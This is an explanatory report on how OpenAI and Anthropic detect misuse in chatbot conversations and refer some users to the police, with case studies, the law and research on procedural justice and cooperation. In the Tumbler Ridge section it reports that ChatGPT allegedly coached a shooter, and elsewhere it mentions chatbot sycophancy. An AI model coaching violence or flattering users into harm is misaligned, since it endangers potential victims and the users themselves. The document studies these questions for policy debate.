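# How misuse monitoring by AI providers affects user trust and the reporting of harms

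## How AI providers watch for misuse, and what can follow

AI providers, the companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT (OpenAI) and Claude (Anthropic), monitor for misuse by checking what users write for rule violations and signs of danger. Software checks first, and employees read some of what it flags. Most cases involve only the company and the user, who may lose the account. In a few cases, the company alerts a parent or the police.

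The case for monitoring is that people sometimes type a plan before they carry it out. But monitoring may also make users less willing to cooperate, meaning to help the provider voluntarily. Cooperation includes honest user disclosure, which is what people tell a chatbot about themselves, including dangerous or shameful thoughts. It also includes help-seeking, such as asking a chatbot what to do or where to turn in a crisis, and reporting flaws and dangers, such as a way round a model's safeguards or a threat that somebody else has made. Detection depends on honest disclosure, because software can find a plan in a conversation only if the user has written it there.

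Arguments about how misuse monitoring affects user trust and the reporting of harms borrow three terms from the study of policing and surveillance. Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority makes decisions and treats people, judged by whether it hears them, stays neutral, shows respect and acts from motives they can trust. Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make rules and decisions and that people ought to obey it. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech, searching or help-seeking because they fear surveillance or punishment. Scholars developed these ideas mostly with states in mind, so it is unclear how far they apply to companies that sell subscriptions.

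### From a message to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the company's procedure from detection to referral. In an invented example, a man writes to ChatGPT over several evenings about the manager who dismissed him. At first he only complains. Later he asks what time an office car park usually empties, and on the last evening he writes that the manager is going to be sorry.

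The chatbot is the first to respond to misuse. OpenAI trains its models to refuse instructions or planning help that could enable violence, while still allowing neutral questions about violence. Separately from these refusals, OpenAI monitors both what users write and how they behave, and it lists several tools for doing so. Classifiers are models that sort text or images into categories, such as "threat" and "no threat". Reasoning models work through a passage step by step before reaching a judgement. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, and blocklists hold items that the company has already decided to bar.

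Half of these tools would not catch the man in the example, because he has uploaded no file and has probably used no word that belongs on a list. A classifier given only his question about the car park would treat it as an ordinary question. OpenAI acknowledges that a single message may look harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. A system able to catch him must connect what he wrote on Monday with what he wrote on Thursday. Better detection of slow build-ups therefore requires providers to retain and compare more of what people confide, which is what a wary user would object to.

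According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company detects misuse with classifiers, which are Claude models prompted or specially trained to spot particular breaches. Several can run at once during a conversation. Investigators gave a cruder description in the case of a Florida woman whom deputies arrested over an alleged threat to a sheriff's office. They wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). "Key phrases" is probably shorthand, but a user who takes it literally may suppose that careful wording avoids attention, or that one unlucky word attracts it. Neither is a safe inference, because the system uses language models to judge what users write.

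When the software finds something, it flags the conversation or account for further examination. At OpenAI, trained staff then read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits their access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. OpenAI's reason for using people is that automated systems may detect a signal but miss the intent behind it. If a novelist typed the man's exact sentences as dialogue, a flag on her conversation would be a false positive, meaning a harmless conversation or user wrongly flagged as dangerous. Human review is meant to clear her, but a stranger will have read her draft, and the April post doesn't promise to tell her. The post also doesn't give the number of flags or the share that staff dismiss, so nobody outside the company can work out how many harmless users are flagged for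 each dangerous one.

Reviewers can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a breach of the rules, or send the case up for further review. If a breach merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Anthropic (2026) lists a gentler scale on its Transparency Hub, from warning to suspension to termination. OpenAI has since added intermediate steps. In late October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. Ending a chat is a mild sanction, but the software can impose it before any employee has looked at the conversation.

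OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply when they show signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies law enforcement. This is a proactive referral, in which a provider reports a user to the police or another authority that has not asked for the report.

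The outcome depends largely on how OpenAI interprets "imminent and credible". The company calls its criteria flexible and says that a user need not have spelled out target, means and timing. The man in the example has identified a target and hinted at a place, but has not mentioned a weapon or a day. If the rule required all three elements, he would face a ban at most, but under OpenAI's rule the police might visit him. OpenAI has good reason for the looser rule, because it had banned the account of the person who later carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and had not told the police. But the looser rule also means that a user who reads the published criterion cannot tell in advance which angry messages would meet it.

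Some alerts go to a parent or a contact the user has chosen, rather than to the state. OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's when its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. It tells parents only what they need to support the teenager and does not share the conversations. Constantin reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted linked parents if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In April, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify when the user may need support.

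These arrangements treat danger to oneself and danger to others differently. When a user writes about suicide, ChatGPT offers crisis lines and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone close, and in the most serious cases it directs them to emergency help. The criterion for police referral covers only harm to others. Anyone who claims that monitoring deters people from seeking help has to specify which kind of danger those people want help with, and whether they know that the two are treated differently.

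### Three routes to the authorities

AI providers give authorities information about users when they answer government requests, file legally required reports of child sexual abuse material, or refer cases on their own initiative. These three kinds of disclosure follow different rules, and their numbers differ by several orders of magnitude.

Police and other government agencies can request user data from AI providers. Under its policy on such requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it gives US authorities "non-content" data, such as a name, an email address or payment details. For content, meaning what the user typed or uploaded and what the model produced, it requires a warrant or its equivalent. Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with an Irish subsidiary, which requires a judge-authorised order for requests from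 the Irish authorities. An agency that has no time for legal process can file an emergency request, which must describe the emergency and explain how the data would avert it. OpenAI tells the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, as when a warning could put someone in danger. Anthropic has a similar rule on notifying users, with an exception for emergencies that may involve imminent physical harm or death.

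The table combines OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 with the newer totals on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of request to OpenAI | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for content almost doubled from one half-year to the next, and non-content and emergency requests nearly tripled. The totals don't show whether this came from growth in users or from growing interest among investigators. Not every request led to disclosure, especially in emergencies, where OpenAI disclosed data in one case out of ten. The table leaves out US national security requests because the law allows companies to publish them only as ranges; OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249. Anthropic received far fewer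 requests in the same six months: 2 for content, 20 for non-content data and none in emergencies. It supplied data in 9 of the 22 cases.

Reports of child sexual abuse material fall under a different US federal law, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A. It requires a provider that learns of apparent material on its service to report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law does not require providers to search for such material, but OpenAI and Anthropic both do. According to OpenAI, a report may include information about the user and the victim as well as the material itself, and NCMEC reviews the report and passes it to law enforcement.

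OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. This total doesn't equal the number of people reported, because the company may send several reports about one user or file, and it includes supplements to earlier reports. Most of the reports probably concern files rather than what users confided in a chat, if Anthropic's breakdown for the same period is any guide. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which detects known files, and another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new material. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor, and these categories leave 254 reports unexplained. Someone who hesitates to tell a chatbot about a frightening thought can therefore infer little from OpenAI's total about their own risk of being reported.

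This route may overlap more with help-seeking in future. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. A person who is troubled by an attraction to children but has not acted on it is an obvious candidate for such help, but also has a clear reason not to disclose the attraction on a service that reports users.

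Providers use their own judgement in making proactive referrals. In the United States the main rule is 18 U.S.C. § 2702, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars companies that carry or store the public's communications from giving their contents to the government, with some exceptions. One exception lets a provider disclose communications to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers account records. A provider may therefore report the man with the grudge but doesn't have to. It needs a sincere belief, but not proof, which leaves room for criteria as flexible as OpenAI's. The same exception covers the emergency requests in the table, in which the government contacts the provider first.

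Congress wrote the Act with email and remote storage in mind, and whether it covers chatbot conversations is not settled. OpenAI's request policy cites a neighbouring section of the Act on preserving data, which suggests that the company assumes the Act covers them. If it does not, its ban on disclosure does not apply, and providers have more freedom to report.

Company policies can allow disclosure on wider grounds than the emergency exception. *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a critical post on the discussion forum LessWrong, discusses a clause that took effect in July 2026. Under it, Anthropic may share personal data, including conversations, if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to comply with the law, to prevent serious harm to a person or property, to deal with fraud or other illegal activity, or to enforce its terms and protect itself and others. The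 emergency exception does not include harm to property or fraud. Where the Act applies, disclosing conversations on those grounds would require another exception, such as the user's consent, and a court would have to decide whether clicking "agree" counts as the right kind of consent. The clause shows what Anthropic reserves the right to do, but not how often it does so.

There is almost no public data on how often AI providers make proactive referrals to law enforcement. Neither OpenAI's transparency page nor Anthropic's hub includes a count. The only available figure comes from an OpenAI post of 30 October 2026, which reported more than 200 referrals between July and September. As Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to an arrest,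 or how the total compares with any earlier quarter.

OpenAI added that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of spending two months telling ChatGPT how he would attack the police and murder his son, who was eight. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His detention must have begun in June, so the referral that led to it cannot be one of the 200. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the police received less context than OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to weigh.

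ChatGPT conversations probably come to police attention more often through OpenAI's own referrals than through warrants. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or 14 a quarter. It then made over 200 referrals in a single quarter, about fourteen times as many. Content requests, the ordinary route by warrant, had averaged about 73 a quarter. The periods do not match, and requests were rising fast, so the true ratios may well be lower. In its request policy, OpenAI promises users advance notice of government demands, but its April post makes no equivalent promise to users whom the company reports on its own initiative.

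OpenAI may release more data in the Community Safety Report it has promised to publish every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to including referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

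## Three views of how far monitoring should go

People who argue about how far misuse monitoring should go often cite two cases. OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 without telling the police, and eight months later that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In September 2026, Anthropic told the police about a Florida woman's messages to Claude. Deputies arrested her, and according to the sheriff, she told them that she uses AI like a diary. The first case seems to show that staying silent is reckless and the second that reporting breaches a user's confidence, but both are a little more complicated than that.

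### Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's letter

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, on 26 February that reviewers had banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for a referral. The conversations were about gun violence, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026).

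After the ban, the user kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed it, and the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public. A ban without a referral can therefore leave both the police and the provider worse informed, because the police don't know about the user and the provider has to identify the same person again.

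Two days before the letter, Solomon and three other ministers had met with OpenAI. At their request, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. She also promised better detection of returning users, periodic checks of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence, and referrals to local help for users in distress. OpenAI would work with the Canadian government on its referral criteria and on transparency about its reports to the police.

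The change that matters most to users, the loosening of OpenAI's referral criteria, came earlier. O'Leary wrote that the company had moved to its present criteria over "the past several months" and would refer the June 2025 account under them if it discovered it today. The timing suggests that OpenAI loosened the criteria before the shooting, when the banned account was already in its records. Apparently nobody applied the new criteria to that account, and OpenAI does not promise in the letter to review old bans.

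It is also uncertain what the police would have done with a referral. They would have had eight months to act, but perhaps no crime to charge. Karadeglija (2026) notes in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that, by late September 2026, media reports suggested ChatGPT had coached the shooter. If it did, part of the failure lay in the chatbot's answers, which a stricter reporting rule would not have changed.

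### Florida, San Francisco and South Korea

Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude at 5:10 on the morning of Saturday 26 September that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office. A little after one o'clock the next night, she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company reported her. Deputies detained her at home without incident. Constantin reports that she was charged on 30 September with a felony under a Florida statute against written or electronic threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The court appointed a public defender for her and set her arraignment for 2 November.

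TechSpot explains that the statute applies only to a message that the writer sends, posts or transmits in a way that lets another person view it. A paper diary in a drawer would not qualify, but a chat with Claude might, because Anthropic's employees can read it once software has flagged it. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the woman was apparently unaware that employees could do so. If prosecutors rely on those employees as the possible readers, and a court agrees, monitoring will have supplied an element of the offence as well as uncovering it.

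Anthropic had made a similar report in San Francisco a few weeks earlier. On a Friday afternoon in August, Brinsa writes, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the city's police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. A spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard, the local news site that broke the story, that this was the company's safeguards process "working as intended". The man said he had been joking. By 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* places the report to police in the previous year, which conflicts with Brinsa's dates and looks like a mistake.

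According to Common Dreams, Anthropic told officers that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic" but did not give them transcripts, so the police had to rely on the company's interpretation of the threat. More than three days also passed between the message and the call. That was slow if the danger was imminent, and if the delay was acceptable, the company had time to prepare a fuller account for the police.

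Anthropic seems to have shared more in a case that became public in December. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* describes a man in South Korea who threatened the company's headquarters in a conversation with Claude. Anthropic gave his messages and user data to the FBI, and South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials. Two of these three referrals therefore involved threats against Anthropic itself. That proportion may not be typical of its referrals, since the company publishes no count and journalists learn of only some of them.

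### Detecting widely and reporting more

Supporters of more reporting argue that when a provider's employees have read what looks like a plan to kill, and can alert the police with a single call, a promise of privacy does not justify staying silent. They consider a needless police visit, which frightens or humiliates someone, far less serious than a massacre that cannot be undone. The police can also judge a threat better than a reviewer in San Francisco, because they can find out whether the user owns a gun and whether neighbours have complained before. Supporters therefore think a company should leave that judgment to the police rather than wait until it is sure.

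Canadian politicians have pressed this case hardest. In February the ministers told OpenAI that no community should have to face such a tragedy. According to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026), British Columbia's attorney general said in September that she had asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that somebody would be accountable when AI is involved. The province has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming the company could have prevented the shooting.

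The law professor Anat Lior proposes something more limited, a duty to warn modelled on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In that case a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her in 1969. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the circumstances, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

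A duty modeled on *Tarasoff* appeals to people who want more reporting without a general search for dangerous thoughts. It applies to a serious threat against someone the provider can identify, and it leaves the rest of the conversation private. The analogy is imperfect because a therapist has met the patient and can ask another question before deciding, while a reviewer has a transcript and perhaps an email address. *Tarasoff* also shows that telling the police may not be enough, since the psychologist had told them and the patient still killed the woman he had threatened.

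A narrow duty might cover only some of the known cases. In Florida and San Francisco the users named a target and mentioned a gun, so a *Tarasoff* rule would probably have required Anthropic to act. OpenAI says that it saw no credible and imminent planning in the Tumbler Ridge account. If that user had named no victim by June 2025, a narrow duty would not have applied, and this was the only one of the cases in which people died. Lawmakers who want to be sure of catching the next such account need something closer to OpenAI's flexible criteria, which will also flag many people who sound like the shooter but are not dangerous.

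Liability also gives companies a reason to report more. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University quoted by Common Dreams, has some sympathy for Anthropic, because a company that stays silent faces "significant liability if, in fact, a crime does occur", while one that reports a harmless user faces much less. Goldman expects companies to over-disclose as a result, knowing that some of the people they name are no danger. Supporters of wide reporting can accept this for the sake of safety, but they then have to include the harm to those people when they assess the policy.

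### Keeping conversations confidential by default

Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, a health ethicist, would start from confidentiality instead. In medicine and law, people cannot get help with a problem they dare not describe, so professionals treat confidentiality as the rule and make exceptions to it. Many people have violent thoughts that they will never act on, and writing them down may help get rid of them. If doing so could bring deputies to their door, sensible people will leave out the worst part, and the chatbot will have no chance to calm them down or refer them to someone who can help.

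Confidentiality by default still allows for warrants and real emergencies. The provider would need a strong reason to have an employee open a conversation and a stronger one to pass it on, and users would not have to sound harmless to have privacy. Strong confidentiality can also coexist with a narrow duty to warn, as it does for therapists in California.

Civil-liberties groups also object that monitoring can give the state access to private chats. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal charity, hosts The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, a commentary on the federal bill that would regulate chatbots. It warns that companies will take the bill as encouragement to hand over sensitive chats, and that the police may then obtain private communications that would otherwise require a judge's permission. When a provider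 volunteers a conversation, its reviewer in effect decides in place of a judge whether the grounds are sufficient, and there is no public record of the decision.

Some critics also expect monitoring to spread from threats to dissent. Common Dreams cites an investigation by the American Prospect, a political magazine, into an Anthropic job advertisement for an intelligence specialist whose subjects would include terrorism, crime and activism. An Anthropic security manager also described using an outside firm's alerts to keep executives away from a protest. This evidence concerns corporate security and the tracking of public events, and does not show that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for activists. But users who hear about both this security work and the monitoring of conversations may confuse the two.

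Monitoring may also drive users elsewhere. Wilkins remarks that people now have so many chatbots to choose from that one company's vigilance may come too late to stop the next attack planned with AI. Someone planning violence who knows about the monitoring can switch to a service with laxer rules or run a model on their own computer, where no provider sees the conversation. Monitoring would then miss careful planners and catch people who are impulsive, drunk, joking or ill.

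Tumbler Ridge is the hard case for this view. OpenAI's reviewers had already broken confidentiality by reading the conversations, yet they took no action outside the company. A defender of confidentiality can answer that the exception for emergencies should have covered the account, or that no reasonable exception would have covered it on the facts of June 2025. The first answer brings the rule closer to OpenAI's present one. The second requires the defender to say openly that protecting people's ability to speak freely may mean accepting some preventable deaths.

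### Keeping detection under published rules

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, is among those who would keep detection but bind it to published rules and fair process. People who hold this view expect companies to keep scanning whatever critics prefer, and think some of what they find is too serious to ignore. They object to how companies decide what to do about it. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies list what the company may do but omit who decides, how fast, against what threshold, and what happens to conversations that fall below it. He does not argue that Anthropic should have stayed quiet in Florida or San Francisco. He cites a November paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, in which Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta disclose on their websites about handling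 violent content.

Anthropic's published wording supports the complaint. Tom's Hardware, quoted by Slashdot in *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), compared the company's privacy policy with its report on government requests. The policy's clause on serious harm includes harm to property, but the report's standard for emergencies does not. The two documents cover different situations, so they need not contradict each other, but users can't find a single answer in them about what would lead to a call to the police.

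Published rules could have improved the San Francisco referral without preventing it. They could require the company to send the police the relevant messages in context, which would have let officers judge the joke for themselves. They could also set a deadline for urgent cases and bring in an outside reviewer when the threat is against the provider, because a company that judges threats to its own staff is hardly neutral. But anyone who receives a death threat may call the police, and Anthropic had reason to be nervous. Brinsa notes that days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. Outside review would therefore have to be quick or happen after the company calls the police.

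Fair process also protects people from hoaxers who impersonate them. When OpenAI first disclosed that it refers some users to the police, Futurism asked how it would guard against swatters, who send armed police to other people's homes. A swatter could pretend to be the victim and type threats into a chatbot. A provider that checks who is behind an account before reporting a name, and corrects its mistakes afterwards, is less useful to a swatter than one that forwards whatever its software flags.

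The other two camps both object. People who want more reporting worry that a careful abuser could use a precise published threshold to learn how close he can go, and that procedure takes time. People who want confidentiality reply that a fair procedure for reading private conversations still involves reading them. An appeal may restore a banned account, but it cannot undo an arrest. The Florida woman has a lawyer and a court to hear her, which is far more process than any provider offers, but she gets it only after being jailed or charged. By then, the experience would already have done most of its damage to her willingness to confide.

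### Bills and lawsuits

Canada's main proposal, Bill C-34, is closer to published rules than to a duty to report. The government introduced it in the House of Commons on 10 June 2026. The bill would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies and would include crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026). Barry Sookman's *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026), a lawyer's overview, adds that it would create a Digital Safety Commission. Administrative penalties could reach $10 million or 3 per cent of gross global revenue, whichever is greater, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, and the maximum for offences is higher.

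Section 58(1) would require companies to give the commission a safety plan disclosing their criteria and processes, "if any exist", for reporting chats to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police when the chats suggest a risk of death or serious bodily harm to another person. The section does not itself require a company to report anyone. But the Epoch Times commentary may be right about its practical effect, because a company that has to describe its reporting process to a regulator, with large penalties elsewhere in the same law, will feel some pressure to have one.

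The advocates rdnewsNOW interviewed called the bill a good first step. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said its effect would depend heavily on how the details are worked out. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted Ottawa to go further and address sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. His concern bears on the reports that ChatGPT coached the shooter, because a model that pushes back on a violent plan does some good before any reviewer sees the case. On 29 September Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija reported that it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or separate legislation.

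In the United States, the Stored Communications Act permits emergency reports but does not require them. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report to a state office each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but these reports contain only totals and do not name users.

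Lawsuits may do more than statutes to change what American companies report. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to harms including the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. If courts begin to award damages against providers for failing to report threats they saw, providers will in effect have a duty to report. They will also have to guess how serious a threat must be before they have to report it, which a statute could specify.

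### Where the disagreement turns on facts

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much privacy people should give up to save a life, and legislators can't settle that with a study. But each view also depends on claims about how people behave, and these could turn out to be false.

Supporters of wider reporting assume that detection prevents a good deal of harm. But a referral prevents an attack only if the user meant to carry it out, the police responded effectively and nobody else would have stopped it. Tumbler Ridge shows that a future killer can come to a provider's attention months in advance, but a single case does not establish how often that happens or how many people who wrote similar things did not go on to hurt anyone.

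Defenders of confidentiality assume that monitoring silences people, but the harm depends on who is silenced. If monitoring mostly deters users from asking for help with an attack, few people will object. If it deters people who have frightening thoughts but no intention of acting on them, they lose help and nobody is safer. It may also silence a third party, such as a sister who wants to ask a chatbot what to do about her brother's threats but fears that he will be reported to the police.

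The argument for published rules depends on fairness causing people to cooperate. People who think an authority is fair tend to cooperate with it more, but they may differ from distrustful people in other ways, and good treatment may not change a distrustful person's mind. If it doesn't, a provider could publish excellent rules and still get cooperation only from users who already trusted it.

Notice and appeal also pose a problem because the same message reaches honest and dishonest users. A novelist who learns why the software flagged her chapter can explain herself and carry on, but a man planning an attack learns from the same explanation which words to avoid. How much the notice helps each of them depends on what it reveals, when it arrives, and whether the man could have worked that out anyway by opening a second account.

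## Does fair treatment make people more willing to cooperate?

The argument that misuse monitoring should be bound by published rules and fair process draws on a theory about the police, which the American psychologist Tom Tyler set out in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Criminologists call it the process-based model because it holds that people care about how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. If the model is right and also applies to companies, a provider could keep scanning conversations without losing its users' cooperation, as long as it treated them well. It is uncertain whether the model is right, and more uncertain whether it applies to companies.

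### Tyler's process-based model

The model applies to encounters such as a police officer stopping a driver. The driver has a voice if she can give her side before the officer decides what to do. He is neutral if he goes by the facts and treats her as he would anyone else. He shows respect by being courteous, and trustworthy motives by explaining, for example, that people have died on that stretch of road. According to the model, even if he fines her, she will accept the fine more readily and think better of the police afterwards than if he had cut her off and given no reason.

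Such judgements of fairness then build legitimacy. Researchers mostly measure legitimacy by asking people whether they feel obliged to obey the police even when they disagree with them, and sometimes whether the police share their values. People who regard the police as legitimate should be more likely to comply, by obeying the law and officers' instructions, and to cooperate, for example by reporting a break-in next door. Compliance doesn't imply cooperation, since a user can follow a chatbot's entire usage policy without ever saying anything that would help prevent a harm.

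Psychologists disagree about why courteous treatment affects whether people accept an authority's right to give orders. One early explanation was self-interest, in that people want a say because it gives them some control over the outcome. Tyler and his colleagues argued that people also take their treatment as a sign of their standing in the community. The police represent that community, so a driver treated with contempt by an officer may conclude that she counts for little in it.

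Tyler argued mainly against deterrence, the theory that people obey because they expect to be punished if they don't. In *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing*, Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015) argue that legal authorities relied mainly on sanctions for decades and left the problem of public trust unsolved. Deterrence works even less well for getting people to cooperate. The threat of a fine may slow a driver down, but it will rarely bring a witness forward, because the police don't know what she saw.

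In a study that the Crime and Justice Research Alliance summarises in *Tammy Rinehart Kochel*, people who saw the police as fair and legitimate were more likely to report crime, while a belief that the police were effective made no significant difference by itself. But MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, mention research from some developing countries in which effectiveness seems to matter more than fairness. People there may report a burglary mainly because they expect the police to catch the burglar.

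### Evidence from surveys

Surveys show that the attitudes in Tyler's model are correlated. The largest synthesis, covering 123 studies and 200,966 people, found a correlation of about 0.41 between perceived procedural justice and police legitimacy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Perceived fairness therefore statistically accounts for about a sixth of the variation in legitimacy. The correlation is somewhat stronger among younger people and in more developed countries, groups that include many chatbot users.

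The link with cooperation is weaker. Bolger and Walters (2019) pooled 56 studies in *The relationship between police procedural justice, police legitimacy, and people's willingness*. The overall correlation between fair treatment and willingness to cooperate was 0.20, as Kuen (2024) reports in *Reassessing the process-based model*, so fairness accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences in willingness. Only two of the 56 studies followed the same people over time. Most researchers also ask people whether they would report a crime, not whether they have reported one. People have a reason to say they would, because it takes no effort and saying no sounds bad.

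Another meta-analysis, of 64 studies, looked at compliance with the law. Fairness predicted legitimacy, and legitimacy predicted compliance. Both links held in the longitudinal data alone, but the direct link from fairness to compliance did not. If that pattern is right, fair treatment works mainly by persuading people that the authority is entitled to obedience, so it will do less for an organisation that people don't regard as an authority.

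### Evidence from police programmes

Surveys cannot show what happens when the police change how they behave. *Legitimacy in Policing* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration research network, collected 41 evaluations of police programmes. Each programme either explicitly aimed to increase police legitimacy or used at least one of Tyler's four elements, and each evaluation compared the programme with an alternative, usually ordinary policing.

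| Outcome in the review by Mazerolle and colleagues | Evaluations | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with and confidence in the police | 29 | 1.75 | 1.54–1.99 |
| Compliance and cooperation | 8 | 1.62 | 1.13–2.32 |
| Legitimacy | 7 | 1.58 | 0.85–2.95 |
| Perceived procedural justice | 14 | 1.47 | 1.16–1.86 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that a programme made no difference. If 50 in 100 people complied or cooperated under ordinary policing, an odds ratio of 1.62 would mean that about 62 in 100 did so under the programme, a large gain from a change as small as better manners.

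The figure is less reliable than it looks, and it is very limited evidence about cooperation. Mazerolle and colleagues merged compliance with cooperation because only two studies had measured cooperation, as they explain in a shorter account of the review written for the US Department of Justice. The eight evaluations come from five research reports, only one of which describes a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the new treatment. In that experiment, in Canberra, victims and offenders met at a police-led conference instead of going to court.

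Most of the programmes also changed much more than the officers' manner. Twenty of the 30 reports in the review deal with community policing, which can include foot patrols, special task forces and grants to neighbourhoods. Residents may tell the police more after a foot patrol arrives because the officers treat them fairly, or just because there is now an officer nearby to talk to. The interval for legitimacy runs from a slight loss to a near tripling of the odds, so the review doesn't establish the middle step of Tyler's model.

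### Three field trials

Several of the same researchers then tested the effect of the officer's words alone. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-test operations in Queensland, Australia, to the usual test, which took less than 20 seconds, or to a longer script. According to *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a profile on CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of evaluated programmes, officers using the script told drivers that they had been chosen at random, explained the danger of drink-driving, asked for their views on preventing crime and thanked them at the end.

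Drivers who heard the longer script thought the stop was fairer and were more satisfied with the police. The effect on satisfaction was 0.18 of a standard deviation. The effect on compliance was tiny, at 0.07, which means that a randomly chosen driver from the scripted group would report more compliance than one from the other group roughly 52 times in 100. Compliance also meant only that drivers said they had followed the officer's instructions, at a roadblock they couldn't avoid. More drivers in the scripted group said that the stop had changed their view of the police (17.4 per cent against 12.5), but the change could have been for better or worse. Drivers returned 13.2 per cent of the 21,000 questionnaires that the police handed out.

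A later analysis of the Queensland data traced the whole path from the script to perceived fairness, then to legitimacy, and then to willingness to cooperate. Kuen cites a 2021 objection by Thompson and Pickett. The researchers randomised the script, but nobody can randomise how fair a stop feels to a driver. A driver who already liked the police may both rate the stop as fair and offer to help them, even if the perceived fairness didn't affect the offer.

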